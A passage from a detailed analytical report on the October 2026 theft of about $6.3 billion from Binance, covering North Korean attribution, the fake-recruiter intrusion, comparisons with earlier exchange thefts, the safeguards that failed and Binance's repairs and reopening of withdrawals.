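Kim went beyond a denial and hinted that the United States was responsible. She argued that the current American administration had announced it would confiscate stolen cryptocurrency and keep it as a strategic reserve, so anyone who looks at who ends up with the coins "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident." Her words better fit the reserve of forfeited bitcoin that President Trump ordered in March 2025, though Greig thinks she was referring to the Justice Department's seizure of $15 billion in bitcoin allegedly linked to a Cambodian businessman.

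The argument is weak under either reading. Many governments seize the proceeds of crimes they did not commit, and the forfeiture proceedings in this case also allow the US government to return the money to Binance.

In a second statement on 4 November, she cited the FBI's accusation, joint military exercises and a State Department report on human trafficking as evidence of American hostility, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026). She saw "no need" for talks, amid speculation about a summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un later that month. As reported, neither statement discusses the addresses on the FBI's list or offers any other evidence about the theft. North Korea has denied earlier thefts too, so another denial is weak evidence that it wasn't responsible.

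One of her complaints is partly fair. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) quotes her as accusing the United States of "blindly linking" North Korea to large cyber crimes whenever they occur. Some observers did suspect North Korea before they had any evidence from this case. Within hours, before the tracing firms had reported anything, the technology writer Molly White thought North Korea was "very likely" responsible. She says openly in *It's always North Korea* (2026) that she suspected North Korea because it is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size.

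Past cases are a sensible starting point, but some figures for North Korea's share of losses already include the Binance theft. In the days after the theft, Chainalysis put North Korea's share of 2026 losses from cryptocurrency hacks at almost 90 per cent. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, which appears to cover only the earlier part of the year, gives $620.9 million, or 55 per cent. Adding the $6.4 billion Binance theft to both North Korea's thefts and the world total raises the share to 93 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from attributing the Binance theft to North Korea, so the higher figure is not independent evidence for that attribution.

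Before the Binance theft, North Korea's share of stolen crypto was between half and two thirds. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) puts it at about 59 per cent for 2025. White points out that the share is higher among the very largest thefts, which makes North Korea the obvious first suspect. The case against it still depends on the tracing evidence and whatever evidence the FBI has not published.

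### Evidence about the fake recruiters

The ledgers contain no evidence about the "project director" who wrote to Engineer B. Such evidence would include the fake profile, the chat account, the malicious repository and the server that the false pyenv contacted. Binance has most of this but has published almost none of it. Some of it may no longer exist. According to Greig, Richard Teng wrote on 31 October that the attacker had used "a self-destruct mechanism" that destroyed tools and traces along the way.

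Binance's chronology connects the two kinds of evidence. If the people who infected Engineer B's computer also took the coins, identifying who did one identifies who did the other. The same people probably did both, because the recruiters chose a Binance employee and put hours into one conversation, which suggests they already had a plan for Binance. But hackers sometimes sell access to a company they have entered, and Binance has published nothing that rules out a sale between September and 20 October.

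The method also fits North Korea's record. In September 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned that North Korean hackers were running "highly tailored, difficult-to-detect social engineering campaigns" against employees of cryptocurrency businesses. IC3's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* lists warning signs, including requests to run unfamiliar code as a pre-employment test and to download something onto a company computer. Engineer B encountered both two years later. Binance says fake job offers featured in the 57 suspected North Korean attempts it stopped in 2026.

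An earlier theft ties the method to TraderTraitor in particular. In May 2024 the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million in bitcoin. According to the FBI and Japanese police, a TraderTraitor hacker posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent a programming test containing malicious code to an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software. The attackers then used stolen session cookies to impersonate the employee and probably altered a genuine transfer request from DMM.

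The DMM theft resembles the Binance theft more closely than most of the better-known thefts do. Both began with a recruiter on LinkedIn and a test that ran malicious code, and in both the attackers used an engineer's access to interfere with transfers. These similarities suggest that TraderTraitor was behind the September approach, although other criminals could have copied the method from published descriptions.

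Several North Korean groups use fake interviews. On 18 September 2026 a joint government advisory warned of campaigns that had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. The campaigns appear to be the work of WaterPlum, security researchers' name for the hackers behind a long-running series of fake job interviews known as Contagious Interview. Greig's coverage of fake interviews and exams also links WaterPlum to thousands of infected devices. Researchers generally track WaterPlum separately from TraderTraitor, so the 30,000 infections should not be attributed to TraderTraitor.

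WaterPlum and TraderTraitor may be less separate than their names suggest. Researchers define such groups by their malware, servers and habits, and cannot see the organisation behind them. Two teams working for the same state could share tools, or one could pass a promising victim to the other. A WaterPlum recruiter could have found Engineer B and left the theft to TraderTraitor. Nobody has published evidence of that, but comparing the malicious repository with known WaterPlum samples would be a good way to test it.

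If the attackers infected Engineer B's computer around 3 September, as the Security Alliance's estimate implies, the advisory came about two weeks too late to warn B. It still came a month before the attackers moved to the wallet team's computers.

### The method in earlier thefts

The first of the huge thefts to begin with a fake job was the March 2022 theft from Ronin, a bridge that players of the online game Axie Infinity used to move coins between two blockchains. Each withdrawal needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. The news site The Block reported that a senior engineer at the game's maker, Sky Mavis, had gone through several interviews for a job at a company that did not exist. The engineer then opened the offer document, and spyware in the file gave the attackers access to Sky Mavis's systems. They gained control of four validators there and got the fifth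 approval through an old permission that Sky Mavis had never cancelled.

The Bybit thieves reached the exchange through a supplier. Fortune (2026), citing the FBI, reports that they compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform and stole the developer's credentials. The platform was Safe, which made Bybit's wallet software. The thieves altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, so that the staff saw a routine payment while signing a change that replaced the code controlling the wallet. The thieves then used the new code to empty the wallet.

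In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Greig describes an operation that used fake companies and people alleged to be actors, and attributes it to North Korean groups without singling out TraderTraitor. According to Drift, the attackers took over the administrative powers of its Security Council, a small group whose joint signatures could change how the platform worked.

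| Theft | Way in | Access gained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | Fake job offer to an engineer at Sky Mavis | Five of the nine validators | About $625 million |
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | Fake recruiter and programming test sent to a supplier's employee | The employee's sessions, and a transfer request to alter | About $308 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Compromised laptop of a developer at a supplier | The page on which staff approved transfers | About $1.5 billion |
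| Drift, April 2026 | Fake companies and alleged actors | The platform's administrative powers | About $285 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | Fake interviews and a programming assignment | A deployment token and the wallet-signing service | About $6.3 billion |

The FBI attributes the thefts from DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and Binance to TraderTraitor, along with the theft of nearly $300 million from the cryptocurrency company KelpDAO in April 2026. It blamed the Ronin theft on Lazarus, a broad name for North Korean state hackers. The table leaves out the exchange Bitget, which accused North Korean hackers in October 2026 of stealing more than $387 million, because the accusation does not establish how the thieves got in.

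Much of the Binance theft resembled these cases. Even the strangest step, the delegation of Binance 14, has a precedent in the Bybit theft, where the thieves also used one approval to give their own code control of a wallet. Bybit's wallet was already a contract with replaceable code, while Binance 14 was an ordinary Ethereum account. Such accounts could not be taken over this way until EIP-7702 became active, three months after the Bybit theft.

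Another difference is that the Binance attackers deceived an automatic approval service, while at Bybit human signers looked at a false page. An automatic service works much faster than a committee of signers, which helps explain how the attackers emptied so many wallets in a single evening.

The theft also differed from the earlier cases in the table because it went through Binance's internal AI tool, though how new this was depends on what the tool did.

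Binance's hot wallets held more money than any earlier victim's, so the attackers could steal more than four times what was taken from Bybit without being proportionally more skilled.

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes the Ronin, Bybit and Drift thefts as a progression from basic attacks on hot wallets to sophisticated attacks through suppliers. The Binance theft does not fit that progression well, because the attackers returned to hot wallets and to a fake job like the one behind Ronin, and the September approach did not involve a supplier. North Korean hackers seem to have added new methods while keeping old ones that still work.

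### Did the attackers use AI?

Engineer A was looking for an AI coding tool in June, and the attackers misused an internal tool in October, but neither is evidence that the attackers used AI of their own. A headline about hackers and AI could refer to either tool, or to the separate suggestion that the attackers used AI to write malware, conduct interviews or launder the money.

Outsiders have good evidence only about the laundering, which appears to have used ordinary automation. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, described it as "on autopilot" but thought that people were probably supervising an automated system and that no AI agent was running it. Elliptic also found that the timing looked programmed. A fixed program can send coins to a new wallet every 25 seconds. It costs almost nothing to run and, unlike an agent, would not depart from its instructions while moving billions of dollars.

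The interviews offered more opportunities to use AI. A language model can write fluent messages to a candidate and create a website for a fake company, and other programs can generate photographs or change a face on a video call. Garcia reports that North Korean workers who take remote technology jobs under false identities have used AI to hide their locations. Binance has not said that the recruiters used any of these methods, and Engineer B's description of the calls would be weak evidence of whether they did, because a good imitation would have looked normal.

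The attackers quite possibly used AI to help write their programs, as most programmers now do. Signs of AI use in the code from Engineer B's computer would therefore be weak evidence of who wrote it or how capable they were.

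## Which safeguards failed and what Binance changed

Binance already knew about fake recruiters in September. It ran monthly phishing simulations, which send staff harmless imitations of an attack to see who falls for them. Some of these used job-interview scenarios. Jimmy Su, its chief security officer, had publicly warned about the tactic. Binance's *The Human Firewall*, a profile of its security staff online by December 2025, describes a team that monitors the company around the clock, vets AI systems and expects capable attackers to adjust their malware to avoid detection.

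The profile also discusses the reverse form of hostile recruitment, in which attackers get job seekers hired at a company to collect data or spread malicious tools. Human Resources Director's *Fake job interview behind US$6.3bn Binance heist puts hiring on notice* (2026) cites research by the security firm Recorded Future on one group of North Korean operatives who applied for jobs at more than 1,100 companies. An employer can catch false applicants by checking documents and references during hiring, but it has no such opportunity when an employee privately looks for a job elsewhere, as Engineer B did.

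Phishing simulations have a similar weakness. They usually arrive through the company's own email or chat, and an employee loses nothing by reporting a suspicious message. Engineer B heard from the "project director" on a job platform and had reason to hope the offer was real. Binance has not disclosed how its staff did in the simulations or whether Engineer B took part, so the September infection does not show that the training was useless. The training may have helped stop other attempts.

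### Why 57 stopped attempts give no success rate

Binance says its security team "detected and prevented" 57 suspected North Korean cases in 2026, more than one a week. The attackers tried fake interviews, fake developer tools, tampered software packages, browser extensions and fake video-conferencing programs.

The count shows that Binance was under steady attack, but not how good its defences were. If *m* is the number of attempts that the security team missed, the share it stopped is

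57 / (57 + *m*).

The share is 98 per cent with one missed attempt and 75 per cent with nineteen. Binance can count the 57 from its own records, but a missed attempt leaves no record until it causes damage or someone finds it. On 28 October, the company would have had no reason to count Engineer B's infection, which was already several weeks old.

Binance does not define "case", which could mean a single malicious message or a campaign lasting months. The June infection is hard to classify because the security team caught it but the intruder still learned who worked on the wallets.

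Safeguards that stop 98 per cent of attempts would still be weak protection against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real attempts vary in quality and attackers learn from failures. But it shows why a company in Binance's position should plan for some deceptions to succeed.

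### A control for each link

The attackers still needed several steps to succeed after deceiving an engineer. The table gives a control that could have stopped each step and compares it with the changes Binance and Muncaster report. Binance has not published its old settings, so the controls and their costs are inferences from how the attack worked.

| Link in the chain | Control that could have stopped it | Cost to engineers | Reported change |
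|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A installs software found through a search engine | Computers accept developer tools only from a catalogue that the company checks | Waiting for new tools and versions | Partial: tighter device controls and more security scans, but no mention of a catalogue |
| Engineer B runs interview work on a company computer | Outside code runs only on a separate, disposable machine | Extra steps for people who often test unfamiliar code | Partial: the same device controls and scans |
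| The AI tool opens a way to colleagues' computers | The tool has only its current user's rights and cannot run commands on other people's computers | A less capable tool and more requests for permission | Yes: a rebuilt tool and new access controls, without details |
| Engineer A's computer holds a deployment token | The token expires quickly and works on one computer, and a second person approves each deployment | More logins, and waiting for a colleague during urgent repairs | Partial: Binance cancelled engineers' credentials and tokens but has not described the new ones |
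| The signing service accepts the attackers' requests | The service checks each request against withdrawal records, limits amounts and refuses delegations | Little in ordinary work, though false alarms would delay payments | Partial: stronger risk controls, with signing policy still under review on 3 November |
| Binance has to cancel the delegation | Staff prepare and rehearse the procedure | Time for drills | Under review on 3 November |

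The two laptop controls would be harder to apply than they look. Many companies use software that lets only approved programs start, but a developer's list has to include Terminal, Python and package managers, which will run almost any script. Both the tampered Homebrew and the malicious assignment could have run through these approved programs. To stop them, the company would also have to restrict scripts, which developers run for much of their daily work.

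A disposable machine for outside code is a better defence because it would hold no company credentials and have no connection to the internal AI tool. But the engineer has to choose to use it, and someone secretly interviewing elsewhere is unlikely to ask their employer for a safe place to do the test. Using a personal computer would have protected Binance much better, although it would have exposed Engineer B's own accounts.

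The second approval in the fourth row would also need to be set up carefully. By 29 October the attackers controlled the computers of both Engineer A and Engineer C. If C could have approved A's deployment with a click, the attackers could have supplied both halves of the approval. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key would make this harder, provided they can see accurately what they are approving, which the signers at Bybit could not.

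Binance could also have set up an alarm for when one engineer's deployment credentials appear on another engineer's computer. The attackers used A's credentials from C's machine in a session that began at 17:15 UTC, and the first coins left at 20:05, so the alarm might have given the security team time to act. It would sometimes go off for harmless reasons, such as two engineers working together on one machine. Binance reports no alert from this period.

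### What the signing service should have refused

The signing service offered the last good opportunity to prevent the theft. Binance writes that the attackers started transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process", so any limits that existed only in that process did not apply. The company is also reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that it had rules about what the service could sign and that some requests fell outside them. That phrase alone is weak evidence of how the system worked.

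Matching requests to withdrawals is mostly straightforward, because an exchange knows which customers have asked for money. But an exchange also moves coins between its own wallets without a customer request, so the service would need a separate list of approved company addresses. The withdrawal records and the address list would both have to be stored where the attackers' container could not change them. Otherwise the attackers could have added false records before asking for signatures.

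Limits on amounts would have helped against the ordinary payments, which account for roughly $3 billion of the loss. They would not have stopped the delegation of Binance 14, because the authorisation for a delegation moves no coins and contains no amount. To stop it, the service would have had to recognise that type of message and refuse to sign it. If Binance never used delegations itself, this refusal would not have affected its engineers' work.

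A ban alone would not have made the wallet safe, and it works much better alongside limits on amounts. The attackers could have responded to a ban by going back to ordinary payments and requesting a signature for each of the 64 assets in Binance 14. Limits on amounts would then have restricted those payments, if Binance had any that covered them.

Binance had an alarm for large transfers, but it did not prevent most of the loss. According to the company's chronology, the alert came after the attackers had taken the XRP, about 970,500 SOL (the coin of the Solana network) and 44.2 million OP (Optimism's token). Greig puts these first transfers at almost $400 million. The bitcoin theft and the delegation followed, so more than 90% of the loss came after the alert.

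Binance does not give the alert's exact time. The first XRP left at 20:05 and the delegation took effect just before 20:21, so staff had at most about 16 minutes to prevent it. That is very little time to confirm that the transfers were hostile, find someone with the authority to stop payments and have them stopped. An automatic limit could have paused signing before staff investigated. Such a limit would occasionally delay real customers, which is probably why an exchange would prefer an alert.

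The final control would have been a tested procedure for cancelling a delegation with a new signature from the MPC system. A cancellation signed in advance would have become invalid within seconds as the wallet's transaction count rose. Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10 on 30 October, 14 minutes after the last unauthorised transfer. Practising the procedure on a small wallet beforehand might have saved hours.

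### The dispute over responsibility

Tyler Reguly of Fortra said the failure occurred on the employee's computer. He told Muncaster that companies need controls over "what can be downloaded and executed on a corporate laptop" and over the user's permissions. He acknowledged that developers' laptops are hard to lock down and said companies have to find a "balance point".

Ben Jones of the consultancy Coder Trove is more forgiving of the security software. He told Human Resources Director that the assignment contained custom malware nobody had seen before and that "endpoint protection never saw it." This explains why a program that looks for known threats might fail, but it does not fully answer Reguly, because a control that blocks unapproved code does not have to recognise it as malware.

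Jones thinks employers should treat hiring as a route for attacks, both by fake applicants and by fake recruiters who approach their staff. Coder Trove had described both methods to security and personnel managers in Australia and New Zealand on 27 October, two days before the theft. Jones has an interest in promoting such briefings, but this one shows that the method was also familiar outside Binance. The company could reasonably be surprised by the particular malware or the date of the attack, but had much less reason to be surprised by the use of a fake interview.

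"This was not a single mistake or a single breach," said Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, who described a campaign built over many months. That is a fair answer to those who blame one engineer. The months of preparation explain how the attackers got to the signing service, but not why it signed billions of dollars in transfers that no customer had requested.

Binance has accepted responsibility in general terms and is bearing the loss. Its report includes an apology and the sentence "This should not have happened", but the company has not identified which of its design decisions were wrong. 채 (2026), in *바이낸스, 핫월렛 안전장치 질문에 침묵…경쟁 거래소는 콜드월렛 비율 공개했다*, reported on 6 November that Binance had not answered questions about its hot-wallet safeguards, while a competing exchange had disclosed how much it kept in cold storage. 채 points out that the public ledgers cannot supply the missing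 information because they do not record an exchange's internal controls.

Other critics focus on the wallet system. Donnelly writes that "Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote." Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*, proposes four controls: setting in advance what each key may authorise, checking requests somewhere other than the signer, making permission immediately revocable, and keeping records that reveal any later change. The first three address weaknesses that the attackers used. The fourth would have helped investigators, since the attackers removed some of their traces. Heffernan also wants these controls to use post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. That would have made no difference here, because the attackers obtained genuine signatures rather than forging them.

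The critics of the wallet system have the stronger case. Engineer B made a serious mistake by running the assignment on a work computer, and better laptop controls might have limited the damage. But some of Binance's many engineers will make mistakes, and it was the company's job to make sure that such a mistake could not lose billions of dollars.

### Is it better to limit access or prevent deception?

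The expected loss from this kind of attack is roughly

number of attempts × chance that one succeeds × loss when one succeeds.

Training and laptop security reduce the chance of a successful attack (the second term), while limits on access reduce the loss from one (the third). Halving either term has the same effect on the total, so limits on access are preferable only if Binance could reduce the loss more cheaply than the chance.

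Binance could probably have limited its losses more easily by keeping fewer coins in its hot wallets than by trying to stop more attacks. If it already stopped most attempts, improving further would have meant catching the most skillful and unusual ones. The possible loss was enormous, but it was limited to the amount in the hot wallets. Moving half of those coins into cold storage would have roughly halved what the attackers could take, however cleverly they deceived the engineers. Customers would have faced slower withdrawals whenever demand exceeded the smaller hot balance.

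Withdrawals after the theft give some idea of how much money an exchange needs to pay out quickly. 채 (2026) reports in *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출* that net withdrawals came to $5.2 billion in the 46 hours after Binance began to reopen. They averaged about $113 million an hour, at a time when customers had good reason to be nervous. The attackers took about $2.5 billion from Binance 14 in one transaction, equal to about 22 hours of net withdrawals at that rate.

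This comparison is rough because net withdrawals leave out withdrawals that were offset by deposits, an average hides the busiest minutes, and Binance was reopening in stages. But the gap is so wide that an automatic limit could probably have allowed a severe rush of withdrawals and still interrupted the theft's ordinary payments. Binance would have needed the ban on delegations to protect Binance 14 from the single large transfer.

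Limits on access can also fail, because someone has to be able to change them and attackers will try to find out who. Engineer A's job was to deploy wallet software, so if A's token could also replace the program that enforces the limits, the attackers could have removed the limits first. The limits would need different administrators, with separate computers and credentials. The Drift thieves took over the powers of a similar committee, so even separate administrators would not fully protect the limits.

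Preventing deception also protects company information, which transfer limits do not protect. The June intruder moved no coins but learned who worked on the wallet team. A thief on Engineer B's computer could have copied source code or other company information even if the signing service had refused every false request. Binance therefore has good reason to keep training its staff and checking their laptops, but limits at the signing service should take priority for protecting coins.

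*바이낸스 63억 달러 4시간 만에 털렸다…발단은 6월 직원이 받은 변조 설치 파일* (채, 2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested stronger measures for the whole industry, advising exchanges to spend two years in "bunker mode". It also reports that the Security Alliance found a similar pattern of intrusion at Bitget and elsewhere, which is a good reason for other exchanges to act before they know every detail of the Binance case. But two years of heavy restrictions would be expensive, and exchanges compete partly on how fast they pay, so customers who dislike waiting could move to a rival with fewer restrictions.

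### Repairs, outside reviews and the return of withdrawals

Binance reports that it has closed the entry points it identified and rebuilt or replaced the systems on the attackers' path. The rebuilt systems include the affected wallet system and the internal AI tool. It has also replaced the compromised computers and cancelled the engineers' credentials and tokens. These steps were necessary to remove the attackers. However, Binance had also replaced a computer and changed credentials in June, and the attackers got into Engineer A's new computer four months later.

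The other measures are meant to make a new attack harder. Binance lists tighter device controls, more security scans of employees' computers and stronger risk controls in its wallet services. It has also expanded its use of AI to detect activity that differs from an account's usual pattern. Such a system might flag an engineer's credentials being used on an unfamiliar computer if it is set to treat that as unusual, but someone would still have to respond in time. Binance does not describe any of these controls in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they would have stopped the October attack.

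In early November, Binance was still setting up a security research fund with industry partners, according to Muncaster, who gives no amount or starting date. It was also reviewing its incident response, signing policy and hot-wallet controls. The signing policy matters more to Binance customers than the research fund, because it determines whether another stolen token could lead to another large theft.

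On 23 November Binance announced reviews by three outside firms. Basis Desk's *Binance Hires Mandiant and SlowMist for Security Audits* (2026), an AI-written summary of the company's press release, describes what each contributes. Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, has experience with attacks by governments. SlowMist specialises in blockchain security, and Verichains attacks systems as an intruder would to find weaknesses. Su said the work would identify gaps in the design of Binance's systems and guide improvements.

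This combination of skills suits an attack that began on laptops and ended on blockchains, but Binance announced no date for completing the reviews or publishing the results. Binance chose the firms and presumably pays them, which is normal, but it means outsiders need to see the findings before giving them much weight. In a useful public summary, Binance would at least state whether a newly deployed container can still obtain signatures without a matching withdrawal, which it could do without giving attackers instructions.

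Binance started to reopen withdrawals on 1 November, three weeks before it announced these reviews. It may have had outside help by then, since it had also mentioned hiring a firm to validate its findings, but the public had only the company's word that the rebuilt system was safe. Waiting for a full review would have prolonged a freeze that had already kept customers from normal access to their money for days, and could have made them doubt that Binance still had it.

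According to its report, Binance had replaced 98 per cent of the affected tokens by 31 October and was buying the rest, which were harder to find in large amounts. Even so, IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reported net withdrawals of $4.72 billion on 2 November, though Binance said the outflow was stabilising.

On 26 November Binance said it had restored withdrawals. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that a few networks remained unavailable, which the company attributed to maintenance and scheduled upgrades. Binance directed customers to its proof-of-reserves page, where they can check that it holds at least one coin for every coin it owes on the assets covered. This checks Binance's solvency but does not test the security of its wallets.

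Binance also warned customers that fraudsters might take advantage of the reopening. It said it would never ask customers for passwords or recovery phrases, charge a fee for faster withdrawals, or tell them to move their coins to a "Binance vault".
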